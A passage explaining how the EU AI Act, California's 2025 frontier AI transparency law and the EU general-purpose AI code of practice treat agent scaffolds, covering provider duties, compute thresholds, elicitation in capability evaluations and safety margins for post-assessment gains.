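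The AI Act applies to companies that build scaffolds. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface. A company that sells an agent based on another company's model is the provider of a system, and its duties depend mainly on what the system is for. An agent that screens job applicants, for example, falls under the rules for high-risk uses. The duty to assess systemic risk stays with the model's provider.

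California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a similar threshold. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Computation that a scaffold uses while the model is running doesn't count.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, deals with scaffolds more directly. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, including scaffolds, tools, extra computation for each answer, and fine-tuning. This elicitation has to match what people who might misuse the model could achieve, and also the scaffolds and tools the provider expects in ordinary use. Signatories also agree to set safety margins in case the model becomes more capable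 after the assessment, which is similar to the safety buffer.

The code therefore makes the original provider responsible for anticipating other people's scaffolds. It does not set the size of the margin, and the evidence so far hardly supports a specific number, because experiments have found both a 3-fold and a 1,400-fold improvement in the odds. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can start with a modest margin, watch for new scaffolds and test again, but one that publishes the weights has to choose the margin before anyone knows what those scaffolds will be.
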